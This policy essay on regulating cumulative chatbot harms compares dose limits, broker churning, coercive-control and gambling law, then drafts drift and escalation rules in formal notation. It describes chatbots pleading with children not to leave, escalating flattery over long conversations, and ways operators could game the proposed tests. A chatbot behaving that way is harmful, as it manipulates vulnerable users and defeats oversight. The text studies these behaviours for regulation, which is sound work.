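Federal law forbids people to drive a commercial vehicle while fatigue impairs their alertness, or is likely to, according to the eCFR's section on ill or fatigued operators. This rule addresses the danger directly, but a roadside inspector has no simple way to measure how tired a driver is, or was two hours earlier, while hours are much easier to count. TruckCodex's *Hours of Service Rules (Property-Carrying Drivers)*, a trade guide, gives the daily limits for freight: at most 11 hours of driving after 10 consecutive hours off duty, and no driving beyond the fourteenth hour after coming on duty.

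There is also a weekly limit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) bars freight drivers from driving once they have been on duty for 60 hours in any 7 consecutive days, or 70 hours in 8 days if their company operates every day. If h_d is the number of hours on duty on day d, a driver under the 7-day limit must stop driving when

h_{d−6} + h_{d−5} + … + h_d = 60.

The 60-hour limit applies to a rolling seven-day window, so each new day pushes the oldest one out of the sum. With fixed weeks from Monday to Sunday, a driver could work 12 hours a day from Wednesday to the following Tuesday, a total of 84 hours, without exceeding 60 in either week. Under the rolling window, that driver has to stop at the end of Sunday.

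The rules also define what counts as a break. A meal or a nap generally does not pause the 14-hour clock, and the weekly count restarts only after at least 34 consecutive hours off duty, according to FindLaw's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles*. Washington's chatbot bill does not define what counts as a break.

Hours of driving are an imperfect measure of fatigue. A well-rested driver must stop after 11 hours, but one who barely slept can set out without breaking the hours limit. The general ban on driving while fatigued covers the second driver, so the clear rule and the open standard make up for some of each other's weaknesses.

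### Could chatbots have a dose limit?

The three regimes share five ingredients, although they meet some of them only roughly.

| Requirement | Noise | Radiation | Driving hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Percentage of the daily allowance | Rem | Hours driving or on duty |
| Instrument | Calibrated sound meter or dosimeter | Personal dosimeter | Time records |
| Averaging window | A working day | A year | A shift, and any 7 or 8 days |
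| Evidence linking dose to harm | Loud noise damages hearing, which tests can measure | Cancer risk rises with dose, though low doses are uncertain | Long hours cause fatigue |
| Record for each person | Exposure measurements and hearing tests | Dose history | Hours on duty each day |

The obvious limit for chatbots, a cap on minutes of use, would be like a noise rule that ignored loudness. It would count an hour of help with algebra the same as an hour in which the chatbot begged a child not to leave. A regulator could try to copy the noise formula by setting an allowance, T, for each kind of conversation, with more minutes for algebra than for romance, but nobody has the evidence to set those allowances.

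Kirk and colleagues' score for relationship-seeking is the closest equivalent to a decibel scale. But attachment peaked at a moderate score, so the exposure allowance would have to shrink as the score rose to that point and then grow again. Even conversations about algebra might not warrant a generous allowance, since the people who became slightly less lonely in Zhao and colleagues' trial had mostly used ChatGPT for productivity.

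People also differ in how vulnerable they are. Radiation rules set lower limits for minors and for pregnancies that workers have declared. The noise rule requires hearing protection to reduce exposure to 85 dBA, instead of 90, for workers whose hearing has already worsened. A chatbot operator may be able to establish a user's age, but it can't easily know that a user has just lost a partner or is becoming psychotic. Some vulnerable people may also benefit from a long conversation, whereas workers gain nothing from the noise itself.

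An operator's servers can record minutes of use almost perfectly, but measuring content requires a grader, and graders such as the one Moore and colleagues used are still unreliable. The noise rule requires testers to check a hearing-test machine each day, before using it, on a person whose hearing is known and stable. An operator could likewise run its grader on a fixed set of conversations that experts had already scored, and repeat this whenever the grader changed. This would reveal whether the grader's scoring had shifted, but it wouldn't make a poor grader accurate.

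The right averaging window is uncertain too. A break reminder effectively uses a window of one session. Kirk and colleagues saw reliance grow over four weeks, so a month seems a more sensible starting point. A regulator could also use two windows together to detect both sudden bursts of use and steady habits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, similarly recommends a limit of 2 rem a year averaged over five years, with no single year above 5. Truck drivers recover with rest, but nobody yet knows whether a break would undo dependence on a chatbot, or how long it would need to be.

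The largest gap is the lack of dose-response evidence for chatbots. Regulators can set a limit despite some uncertainty. The NRC set one without knowing exactly what low doses do, but it had good evidence of harm at high doses and could extrapolate downward. A chatbot regulator has no reliable value of β and no firm evidence of harm at high exposure from which to estimate one.

Tracking a person's exposure is easy within one account but difficult across companies. Radiation and trucking rules count exposure across employers, whereas a child who reached a daily cap on one chatbot could open another. To apply the cap across chatbots, competing operators would have to identify the same child and share information about that child's use. Even exchanging only daily totals could considerably reduce the child's privacy.

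### What transfers anyway

Chatbots therefore don't yet meet the conditions for a dose limit, but regulators can use parts of one. Action levels are the most useful part, because regulators need less evidence to require a check than to impose a penalty.

Suppose an operator had to review the account of any minor who used a companion chatbot on 25 of the past 30 days. A lonely child who talks to it every evening would reach this level on the twenty-fifth day. The operator would then have to look for other signs of dependence, such as messages about having nobody else to talk to, and respond if it found them. The number 25 is arbitrary, but a mistaken review does much less harm than a mistaken fine, and regular use alone would not be a breach. A regulator could prove a breach by showing that the child reached the level and the operator did nothing.

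Such reviews would still intrude on many children who were well, so a regulator would have to check how often reviewers found a problem. If nearly every review found nothing, the action level would need to change. The noise rule also requires new measurements when a change in equipment or process might push more workers to the action level. Under an equivalent rule, an operator would have to reassess its users' risk after changing the model or its memory.

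The rolling window in this example matters because a calendar month would split a habit that began mid-month. The rolling window would also count short evening sessions that never trigger an hourly reminder.

ALARA, the duty to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, transfers less well to chatbots. Radiation is an unwanted by-product of the work, whereas an hour with a chatbot may be worth having, so applying that duty to all chatbot use would make little sense. A similar duty could cover features that offer users almost nothing, such as unprompted messages saying that the chatbot missed them. To avoid the NRC's enforcement problem, a regulator would need to name those features.

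Individual records are useful even without a limit. In its 1991 rules, the NRC kept cumulative dose records after it dropped the cumulative limit, citing federal guidance that workers should receive such records. Chatbot users, or the parents of young children, could likewise receive a summary of use over several months. Hearing tests also show the value of comparing people with their own earlier results. An increase in a user's reliance since the first week may be more informative than a single score on a questionnaire with no established cutoff. The operator would have to take the first measurement before heavy use had affected it, and a later change might still have another cause, such as a bereavement.

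ORAU asks for a waiver signed by the worker before it releases a dose history (*Requests for Dose Records*), and a dose history reveals much less about someone than months of private conversation. A chatbot operator could limit the intrusion by deleting transcripts sooner than its daily counts of minutes, invitations and warning signs. An inspector could then still see a pattern that lasted three months, but could not reread the oldest conversations to check the grader's counts.

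## How does the law judge a pattern when each act alone is allowed?

Even without a unit of exposure, a regulator can ask a court to judge a series of acts as a whole. Courts and agencies already judge stockbrokers, employers, abusive partners, betting companies and social media platforms this way. Repetition alone is never enough, because most repeated acts are harmless, so someone also has to prove an excessive cost, a serious effect on the victim or a failure to respond to warning signs. A chatbot rule modeled on one of these laws will work only if a regulator can prove something equivalent about conversations.

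### Trades that are suitable one at a time

A stockbroker who earns a commission on every trade has a reason to recommend too many. Advice to sell shares in one sound company and buy shares in another may be reasonable. But if the broker gives similar advice every day for a year, the commissions can use up the client's savings.

Rule 2111 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, includes a requirement called "quantitative suitability". A broker must have reasonable grounds to believe that a series of recommended trades is not excessive for the client, even if each trade would be suitable by itself. Since June 2020, the federal Regulation Best Interest has imposed much the same duty on brokers who advise retail customers.

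Tribunals rely heavily on two ratios. If E is the average value of the account, P the total purchases in a year, and C the year's commissions and other costs, then

turnover rate = P / E

cost-to-equity ratio = C / E.

The turnover rate is roughly the number of times the broker replaced everything in the account. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return the account must earn just to cover its costs. For an account that averages $50,000, with $350,000 of purchases and $12,000 of costs in a year,

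turnover rate = 350,000 / 50,000 = 7

cost-to-equity ratio = 12,000 / 50,000 = 24%.

According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13*, a turnover rate of six or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading. This account exceeds both levels, and the client loses money unless the investments grow by at least 24%.

These levels are warning signs rather than limits. Tribunals have also found excessive trading at lower ratios, because what counts as excessive depends on the client's circumstances. A rate that suits a wealthy speculator may be far too high for a retiree.

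Ascensus' *FINRA Issues First Reg BI Enforcement Action* describes a case in which FINRA didn't have to identify any single trade as wrong. A broker recommended more than 350 trades to a 63-year-old customer between July 2020 and November 2021, or about one every trading day. The trades cost over $54,000, while the account's average value was less than $30,000, so the cost-to-equity ratio was above 180% for the whole period, or about 127% a year.

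Until 2020, FINRA also had to prove that the broker controlled the account, either formally or in practice. Regulators have since dropped that requirement, so a broker can't avoid liability just because the client made the final decision on each trade. A chatbot rule would likewise need to apply even when the user makes each choice, since the lonely child chooses to open the app every evening.

FINRA can also punish excessive trading without proving bad intent. In its case against the firm Newport Coast, FINRA charged brokers with excessive trading and, separately, with churning, a form of fraud that requires proof of intent or recklessness. It also charged the firm with failing to address red flags. A chatbot law could similarly treat a pattern of manipulative messages as a basic breach and impose a heavier penalty if the operator intended the pattern.

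A regulator could use chatbot logs to calculate something like a turnover rate, by counting how often a child said goodbye and how often the chatbot then urged the child to stay. If the child said goodbye ninety times and the chatbot urged them to stay sixty times, the rate would be 67%, regardless of how long the sessions lasted.

An equivalent of the cost-to-equity ratio is much harder to find. An investor's costs are themselves a loss in dollars, which FINRA can compare with plausible investment returns. Nobody can yet say how many times a chatbot would have to plead with a child to stay before the harm outweighed the comfort the child gets from the conversation.

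### Hostile work environments

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. Harassment that makes the workplace hostile can violate it even if the employer never fires or demotes anyone. A single offensive remark usually isn't enough.

In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a work environment is hostile. These include how often the conduct occurred, how severe it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating or merely offensive, and whether it unreasonably interfered with the employee's work. Judges have no formula for combining these factors, but the more severe the conduct, the less often it must occur. One sexual assault may be enough, whereas offensive jokes may have to continue for months.

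The worker must have found the environment abusive, and a reasonable person must agree. But the worker doesn't have to prove psychological injury. A similar approach would let a chatbot regulator act before a child had a diagnosis.

However, harassment law covers conduct the victim doesn't want. The lonely child enjoys the chatbot's messages, so a test based on how the child feels about them would fail. Courts could weigh frequency against severity if a chatbot mocked a user or pleaded with one who was trying to leave, but that method would be hard to apply to kind messages.

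The Supreme Court's later decision in *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002) is more useful for writing chatbot rules, because it settled how filing deadlines apply to a pattern. Abner Morgan, a Black man who worked for the railroad company Amtrak, filed a discrimination charge in February 1995. Title VII gives workers 180 or 300 days to file, and some of the incidents he reported were older than that.

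The Court distinguished discrete acts, such as refusing someone a promotion, from a hostile environment. Each discrete act has its own filing deadline. A hostile environment "occurs over a series of days or perhaps years", and a single act might not be unlawful on its own, according to a passage reproduced in Wisconsin Law Journal's *00-1614 National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002). The law firm Dorsey (2004) explains that a court can therefore consider the entire series as long as one contributing act falls within the filing period.

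Suppose a chatbot law gave families 30 days to complain, and a parent discovered the lonely child's conversations on the 90th evening. If every message were a separate violation, the complaint would cover only the last 30 evenings. Under Morgan, it would cover all 90 if something in the last 30 contributed to the pattern.

The older acts must belong to the same pattern, though. Morgan's incidents were similar and frequent, and the same managers were responsible. A chatbot operator might argue that a new pattern began when it replaced the model in the second month. A legislature could rule out that argument by defining the pattern as everything one operator's product said to one user, regardless of the model behind it.

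### Controlling or coercive behavior

In England and Wales, a series of acts toward a partner or relative can be a crime. Telling a partner what to wear is not an offense, and neither is complaining about their friends or asking where they have been. Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, headed *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship*, makes such behavior criminal when the prosecution proves four things:

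1. The defendant repeatedly or continuously behaved in a controlling or coercive way.
2. The two people were "personally connected" at the time, for example as partners, former partners or relatives.
3. The behavior had a serious effect on the victim.
4. The defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would.

This offense can't apply to a chatbot operator because the operator is not personally connected to its users, even if its chatbot claims to be a user's romantic partner. But a legislature could use the other three elements in a civil rule.

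Chat logs would make repetition easy to prove. They would also help prove control or coercion if the chatbot had told a child to keep secrets or avoid friends. They would help less if the chatbot had only been warm and attentive, since warmth and attention are not controlling.

The lawyer Harding (2015) explains that an effect is serious if the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or if the behavior had a substantial adverse effect on the victim's daily life. Only the second kind of effect is relevant to most chatbots. Government guidance on the offense lists signs such as changes in how someone socializes, worsening health and poorer school attendance. A parent or teacher could testify to these signs, which are closer to real harm than a score on an attachment questionnaire.

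The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot caused the change. A victim of coercive control can often testify that they stopped seeing a friend because their partner objected, but the lonely child may say only that the chatbot was nicer to talk to. Causation would be easier to prove if the child stopped seeing a friend just after the chatbot criticized that friend.

The knowledge element suits chatbots better. A person "ought to know" whatever a reasonable person with the same information would know. An operator that stores transcripts has a lot of information, so it could hardly claim to be unaware of a pattern that a simple search of its database would reveal. Operators might respond by deleting their records early. A chatbot law could discourage this, much as the radiation rules do for missing dose records, by letting a court draw conclusions against an operator that failed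 to keep required counts.

### A duty to notice gambling harm

British gambling regulation requires less proof of causation. A £20 bet on a football match is lawful, and so is another one the next day. The regulator mainly asks what the company did when the pattern of bets began to look dangerous.

The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* provision requires online gambling companies to have effective systems for identifying and contacting customers at risk. The Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) requires them to use a range of indicators suited to the customer and the type of gambling. These include how much customers spend, how long they gamble, and whether their habits change. If an indicator is strong, the company must stop marketing and offering new bonuses to that customer.

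A company that ignores these duties can lose its license, pay a fine or face prosecution. The Commission can prove a breach by comparing the customer's account with the company's response. It doesn't have to prove that a particular bet, or even the product as a whole, caused an addiction.

Chatbot operators could meet a similar duty with data they already hold, such as late-night use, deleted and reopened accounts, and messages about having nobody else to talk to. A close equivalent of the marketing ban would require operators to stop sending notifications saying that the chatbot missed a child once that child showed strong signs of dependence. Neither the operator nor the regulator would need to determine whether the chatbot had caused the dependence.

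Gambling differs from chatbots in two important ways. Gambling companies need a license, so the Commission can threaten to close them down, whereas most chatbot operators don't need one. A gambler's losses are also a better indicator than minutes of chat, because they are part of the harm as well as a warning sign.

The British duty's effect on harm is much less certain than the Commission's ability to enforce it. The *Customer Interaction Repository Report* by GREO, a gambling research organization, notes that stricter rules in 2019 put more emphasis on outcomes, including whether an interaction worked for the individual customer. But a company's own figures can easily mislead, because companies contact people when their gambling is unusually heavy, and unusually heavy gambling often falls back without any help. Some customers who stop may also have moved to a competitor.

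A fair test would randomly assign some at-risk customers to receive an earlier or more intensive response, then measure their total gambling, including with other companies. A chatbot operator's report that most users cut down after a warning would have the same problems. A legislature that copies the gambling duty should therefore require operators to run such tests. Otherwise, operators may send thousands of pop-up messages that don't work.

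### Social media feeds

The cases against social media companies are the closest digital precedent. They concern products that people use voluntarily, often for years, and in which most individual posts are harmless. American plaintiffs challenged the design of these products rather than single posts, partly because a federal law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish.

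On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing or operating their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley G.M., according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026). She argued that the companies had failed to warn her of risks that led to addiction. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility.

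The Daily Journal reported that the jurors split 10–2 on questions about negligence. A California civil verdict needs the agreement of only nine of twelve jurors. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July.

A negligence claim doesn't require a numerical threshold. The jury compares the company's conduct with what a reasonably careful company would have done, and decides whether any carelessness harmed the plaintiff. In a chatbot case, the plaintiff could prove carelessness with internal documents, such as tests showing that safeguards weakened in long conversations. Proving that the carelessness caused the harm requires evidence about the plaintiff's life, including other possible causes of their illness.

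Families have already sued chatbot companies on similar grounds. They may have an advantage over the social media plaintiffs because the operator's own system writes the replies, which probably weakens a defense based on other people's posts. But even after years of litigation, a jury's verdict that a design was careless doesn't establish how many notifications or compliments would have been acceptable, so other operators learn little about where the limit is.

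State governments have obtained more precise terms through a settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay states up to $17 billion over ten years and to change its products for teenagers, subject to court approval, according to the California Attorney General. Fortune (2026) reported a default limit of two hours a day across all of a teenager's Instagram and Facebook accounts, which only a parent can lift. Teenagers would also lose access between midnight and 6 a.m.

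Those terms are easy to check, and an independent auditor would have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). But the parties negotiated the two-hour figure without having to show that harm begins at two hours. The settlement also sets no legal precedent, so a chatbot regulator could use it as a drafting model but not as legal support for imposing the same limit.

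The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, the Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it, and that its time-management tools were easy to dismiss. It reached similar provisional conclusions about Meta in July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). If a screen-time warning that users can swipe away is inadequate on these apps, the break reminders in American chatbot laws may not achieve much either.

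The Commission's third set of findings on TikTok in 2026, issued on November 6, comes closest to a conversation-level rule. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which the app shows people more and more of a subject once they show interest in it. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. Officials said that such videos, on subjects such as dieting, could look harmless alone but did damage through repetition.

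The investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. TikTok's internal documents showed that the company had already identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. One official said the investigators hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm. A chatbot regulator could similarly sample many conversations and compare the results with what the operator already knew. This would take more work because a video has a fixed subject that an expert can label, whereas a chatbot writes new text for each user, and the user's replies help shape that text.

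This approach is enforceable because the company has a duty to assess and reduce a foreseeable risk. The Commission can prove a breach by showing that TikTok's assessment was poor or its safeguards didn't work, without proving that a particular teenager became ill. Chatbot operators' own safety tests could supply similar evidence. However, the duty currently covers only services that the Commission has designated as very large, so it would not apply to a smaller companion chatbot. The KIDS Act would fill much of that gap for minors.

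All of these EU findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Chan's *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis for the July finding against Meta as "contestable". Officials also keep their specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok may examine the evidence against it, but secrecy still raises a fairness concern because a company that can't see the test in advance has less guidance on how to comply.

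Companies may have better evidence of causation than any outside researcher. Martin reports that an internal TikTok review described a control group, about 10% of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If a chatbot operator randomly assigned users to different versions, a regulator with the power to demand the results could learn whether a design made real users more dependent, including the heaviest users.

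## How can a conversation-level rule be written precisely?

A rule is precise if everyone who applies it to the same transcript reaches the same verdict. "The chatbot's praise must not escalate" is imprecise because two inspectors could disagree about how to measure praise, over how many turns, and compared with what. To write the rule in even simple notation, the drafter has to specify all three.

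The turns of a trajectory are numbered from 1. A grader reads reply t and gives it a score, s(t), between 0 and 1. In the examples below, the score usually measures validation, so 0 means no agreement or praise and 1 means complete endorsement. The same formulas work for other behaviors, such as pleading with a user not to leave. Real graders make mistakes, which affects how much testing a regulator needs, but we assume for now that the scores are right.

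### Measuring a trajectory

The simplest rule is a cap on each reply:

s(t) ≤ c for every t.

A single reply can break this rule, so it isn't a conversation-level rule. It also gives a weaker guarantee for a whole conversation than it seems to. If each reply has a 99% chance of staying under the cap, regardless of what came before, the chance that a hundred replies in a row all stay under it is only 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) treats this kind of multiplication of per-reply probabilities as the naive guarantee and derives a tighter one by grouping similar states of a conversation.

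To limit escalation, a rule can limit the slope, which is the average rise in score per turn. A straight line fitted through the scores of consecutive turns has the slope

b = Σ(t − t̄)(s(t) − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t̄ and s̄ are the averages of the turn numbers and the scores. The rule is then b ≤ b_max.

A slow rise can stay under this limit. A score that rises evenly from 0.20 to 0.65 over ten turns has a slope of 0.05, but the same rise over ninety turns has a slope of only about 0.005. A chatbot that jumps to a high score at turn 3 and stays there has a slope of zero from then on. Such plateaus are realistic, since Dongre and colleagues found that divergence from their reference model did not grow indefinitely.

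A regulator might instead care how long a chatbot holds out. The time to first breach is

τ = min{t : s(t) > c},

with τ = ∞ if no reply exceeds the cap. A rule could require that no more than a share q of test conversations breach the cap within T turns, or Pr(τ ≤ T) ≤ q. Tang and colleagues count collapses this way. They also average how firmly the model held its position over all 25 turns, so that a model that half concedes scores worse than one that doesn't.

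Conversations end at different lengths, and one that stopped at turn 6 can't show whether the chatbot would have failed at turn 8. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a method for training models to stay safe over many turns, uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator for conversations that end without a failure. Medical researchers use the same formula for patients who leave a trial:

Ŝ(t) = Π (1 − d_i / n_i), over all breach turns t_i up to t,

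where n_i is the number of conversations still running without a breach just before turn t_i, and d_i is the number that breach at that turn. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations breach at turn 5, 40 users then leave, and 5 of the remaining 50 breach at turn 8. The estimated share that would get past turn 8 without a breach is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, whereas simply counting the 15 breaches would suggest 85%. The estimate assumes that people who leave early are like those who stay. If they leave because the conversation is going badly, even 81% is too high.

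Every chatbot will sometimes fail, so a rule can also cover recovery. After a breach at turn τ, the rule could require the score to return to c or below within m turns and stay there for the next j turns. *TAF-MED* (2026), a three-turn test in which users say they intend to treat themselves, expresses recovery as the probability Pr(safe at turn 3 | unsafe at turn 2).

Fast recovery can hurt users, though. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes a Reddit post by someone who had relied on one companion for more than a year. When an update made it distant and less warm, the user felt rejected and grieved. A recovery rule for warmth should also limit how sharply the score may fall.

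For harm that comes from repetition, a rule can limit a total over a rolling window. If x(d) is the number of times the chatbot urged a user to stay or return on day d, a limit of N over W days is

x(d − W + 1) + … + x(d) ≤ N.

A rule can also cover users as a group. Let X_u be some measure for user u, such as a questionnaire score or a rolling total, and let U be the number of users. A limit on the share who exceed a level L is

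(number of users with X_u > L) / U ≤ q.

The measured percentage depends heavily on how the rule defines U. A thousand users above the level are 5% of 20,000 regular users but only 1% of 100,000 accounts, most of which may belong to people who tried the chatbot once. If U includes every account, an operator could meet a 2% limit by advertising for new sign-ups, without reducing the number of users above the level.

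### The same question, early and late

All of these measures mix changes in the chatbot with changes in what the user says, so a drift rule relies on repeating one question. Let s₀ be the average score of the chatbot's answers to a probe question in a fresh conversation, and s_k the average for the same question after k turns. The rule is

D(k) = s_k − s₀ ≤ δ.

Both averages need several runs. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models' confidence changes, also asked each question five times, each in a fresh context. It counted as drift only variation beyond that seen among those repeats.

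How a tester asks the question could also affect the answer. Ding and colleagues introduced all 25 probes with the same words, which set the coding task aside for one unrelated question. Their grader saw only the question and the answer, not when in the session they occurred. *SPASM* (2026), a method for simulating people with stable personas, compares answers at set turns with answers from before the conversation and adds up the differences, so a model that drifts early and stays there has more cumulative drift than one that drifts by the same amount only at the end.

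The rule must also specify the conversation before the probe. Drift depends on the subject, and Lu and colleagues even saw models move back toward the assistant in some writing conversations. If operators could choose the script, they would pick a subject on which their model drifts little.

A rule must also define "fresh." After three months of use, stored notes may already have raised the score of the first answer in each new session. If that answer scores 0.60 and the answer at turn 50 scores 0.65, the drift within the session is only 0.05. But a new account might score 0.25 on the same question, so a rule about changes over a user's history has to compare the user's answers with those from an account that has no history.

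Some answers should change because of what the user said earlier. A person who mentions at turn 3 that she is a nurse may properly get a more technical answer about drug doses at turn 20. The tester can allow for this by including the same fact in the fresh conversation.

### A ten-turn example

Suppose a user plans to quit a job and sell homemade candles. The user asks the chatbot about the plan for ten turns without adding new facts, and the validation score rises by 0.05 each turn, from 0.20 to 0.65. The tenth message is a probe question asking whether the plan is sound. In a fresh conversation with the same facts, the answer to that question scores 0.25. These numbers and the limits in the table are illustrative.

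| Rule | What the scores show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No reply above 0.70 | The highest score is 0.65 | Pass |
| Slope of at most 0.03 per turn | The slope is 0.05 | Fail |
| No first breach of the 0.70 cap within ten turns | No breach | Pass |
| Recovery within three turns of a breach | Nothing to recover from | Pass |
| At most five replies above 0.50 in any ten turns | Three replies | Pass |
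| Drift of at most 0.15 on the probe | 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40 | Fail |

If the trend continued, the score would exceed the cap at turn 12, so a ten-turn first-breach test would miss it. Lowering the cap to 0.50 would catch this conversation at turn 8 but also penalize a chatbot that rightly praised a good plan.

The drift result is better evidence than the slope, because a slope of 0.05 alone could mean that the user gave better reasons at every turn. The probe comparison rules that out, since the question and the facts were the same both times.

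A regulator may also want to know how badly a conversation failed. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a measure called robustness, which is positive when a sequence satisfies a rule and negative when it breaks it. Here the conversation's robustness is 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05 for the cap, which it satisfies, and 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25 for the drift limit, which it breaks. A regulator could send small failures to a human reviewer and reserve penalties for large ones.

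### Rules about what must happen next

Some duties concern what a chatbot does after a particular event, like Oregon's duty toward users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts. The general form is that after event A, the chatbot must do B within m turns. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, expresses this as

□(A → ◇_{≤m} B).

The box means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "eventually", here within m turns. If A is a suicidal statement by the user, B is a referral to a crisis line, and m is 0, the chatbot must give the referral in the same turn.

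A rule that requires a chatbot to do something needs a deadline. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay any valid invoice it receives. A company that pays months later still complies, so no log, however long, can prove a breach. If a chatbot's obligation begins at turn t and the deadline is m turns, an inspector knows at turn t + m whether the chatbot has broken the rule.

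It's easy to leave time out of a rule. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers had a language model translate legal statements into code. The code never included time unless they explicitly asked for it, and three translations they had accepted as correct turned out to be wrong.

A rule can also look backward. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a rule checker for AI agents that use software tools, has operators for "once within a given window" and "since". In similar notation, a rule against clinging might be

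□(invitation → ¬once_{24h} goodbye),

where ¬ means "not". The chatbot may then not urge a user to come back within 24 hours of the user saying goodbye.

Some rules are awkward to express in plain temporal logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that the basic notation can express "a drift alarm fires within k steps" but not a limit on a rate over a rolling window, because it has no arithmetic. Richer languages can express such limits. For a regulator, the choice of language matters less than the number, because a short program can count invitations but needs a numerical definition of "frequently."

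Runtime verification means checking a running system against such formulas, and *RV4Chatbot* (2024) applied it to chatbots. According to *SoK*, a newer system called TemporalGuard turns a conversation's messages into true-or-false statements and checks rules about the past over the whole sequence. *LogiDebrief* (2025), which reviews calls after they end, similarly uses a language model to detect whether an action occurred within a time window.

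Alamdari and colleagues tested this division of labor. A language model labeled the events at each step, and an ordinary program checked their order. On logs of AI agents that delivered packages, cooked in a text game and ran simple science experiments, this method found violations more reliably than a language model that judged the whole log by itself. Even small models labeled events well.

In a separate test with artificial logs, smaller models began to misjudge a simple pattern (A, then later B) when about ten steps separated the two events. The strongest models handled that pattern well, but on more complicated patterns their accuracy also fell as the events got farther apart. The events in a conversation-level rule may be hundreds of turns apart, so it makes sense for the grader to label turns and a program to do the counting.

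The program can reach the wrong verdict if the labels are wrong. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their method is correct if every label is perfect, but "the user feels hopeless" is much harder to label than "the agent delivered package 1".

Because a chatbot's replies vary, a regulator might require a response rule to hold in, say, 95% of conversations instead of all of them. *Do You Understand How I Feel?* (2026) uses statistical model checking for a related purpose, to check properties such as empathy in a probabilistic model of a therapy conversation between two people. A guarantee from this method applies to the modeled conversation, so its value depends on how closely the model resembles real users.

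### A clause on drift

Here is one way to draft a limit on drift. The technical code it mentions is a document the regulator publishes and can revise.

> A tester runs a conversation script from the technical code and asks the chatbot a probe question from that code after 10, 50 and 200 turns. The chatbot's average score for unwarranted agreement must not exceed its average in a fresh conversation by more than 0.15. The fresh conversation must use an account with no history and include any facts or requests from the script that should affect the answer.

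A user might say at turn 5, "Please be gentler with me, it's been a bad week." A chatbot that then becomes gentler is doing what the user asked. Under this clause, the tester would put the same request into the fresh conversation. If the request explains the whole change, both answers will be gentle and the difference between them will be small.

It also helps that the clause covers agreement, not tone. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, the grader separates empathy and politeness from endorsement. A chatbot can sympathize about the bad week and still explain that the candle business will probably lose money.

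However, Kirk and colleagues found that a companion chatbot's warmth may be what makes people attached to it. A legislature could decide that an adult's request for more affection raises the limit but a child's doesn't. Legislators would have to judge when to protect people from their own wishes, because a formula can't determine that.

An operator could satisfy the clause by having its chatbot flatter everyone from the first message, because the score would then have little room to rise. The clause therefore needs to be paired with a cap on the score in the fresh conversation.

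### A clause on escalating validation

> Over any 20 consecutive turns on one subject in a user's history, the chatbot's validation of the user's work, beliefs or conduct must not rise by more than 0.15 beyond what new grounds justify.

Most disputes would be about "new grounds". Let g(t) be the validation that the user's case deserves at turn t. The excess is

e(t) = s(t) − g(t),

and the clause limits the rise in e rather than in s. If a student's story really improves over several drafts, s might rise from 0.20 to 0.65 while g rises from 0.20 to 0.60. The excess has grown by only 0.05, so the chatbot complies.

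Someone has to supply g. A teacher could score the drafts without seeing the chatbot's replies, but nobody can reliably judge a quarrel between sisters from a transcript that gives only one side. An easier method is to show the final draft to the same chatbot in a fresh conversation. If the praise scores 0.60 there, the original praise was probably deserved, but a score of 0.30 suggests that the earlier conversation inflated it. This requires no outside opinion of the draft, although it would miss a chatbot that overpraises everything.

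*FIGS* scores sycophancy and calibrated validation separately so that its test doesn't penalize empathy. Only 6% of the sycophancy failures occurred in the first of five replies, and 57% to 63% occurred in the last two, partly because the test increased the simulated pressure and flattery over the conversation.

An operator could exploit this rule by counting every user request for more encouragement as new grounds, then having the chatbot ask "Would you like me to be more supportive?" every few turns. To prevent this, the code could let a request change the chatbot's tone but not its judgment of the user's work, and could disregard requests that the chatbot prompted.

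### Splitting sessions to reset the count

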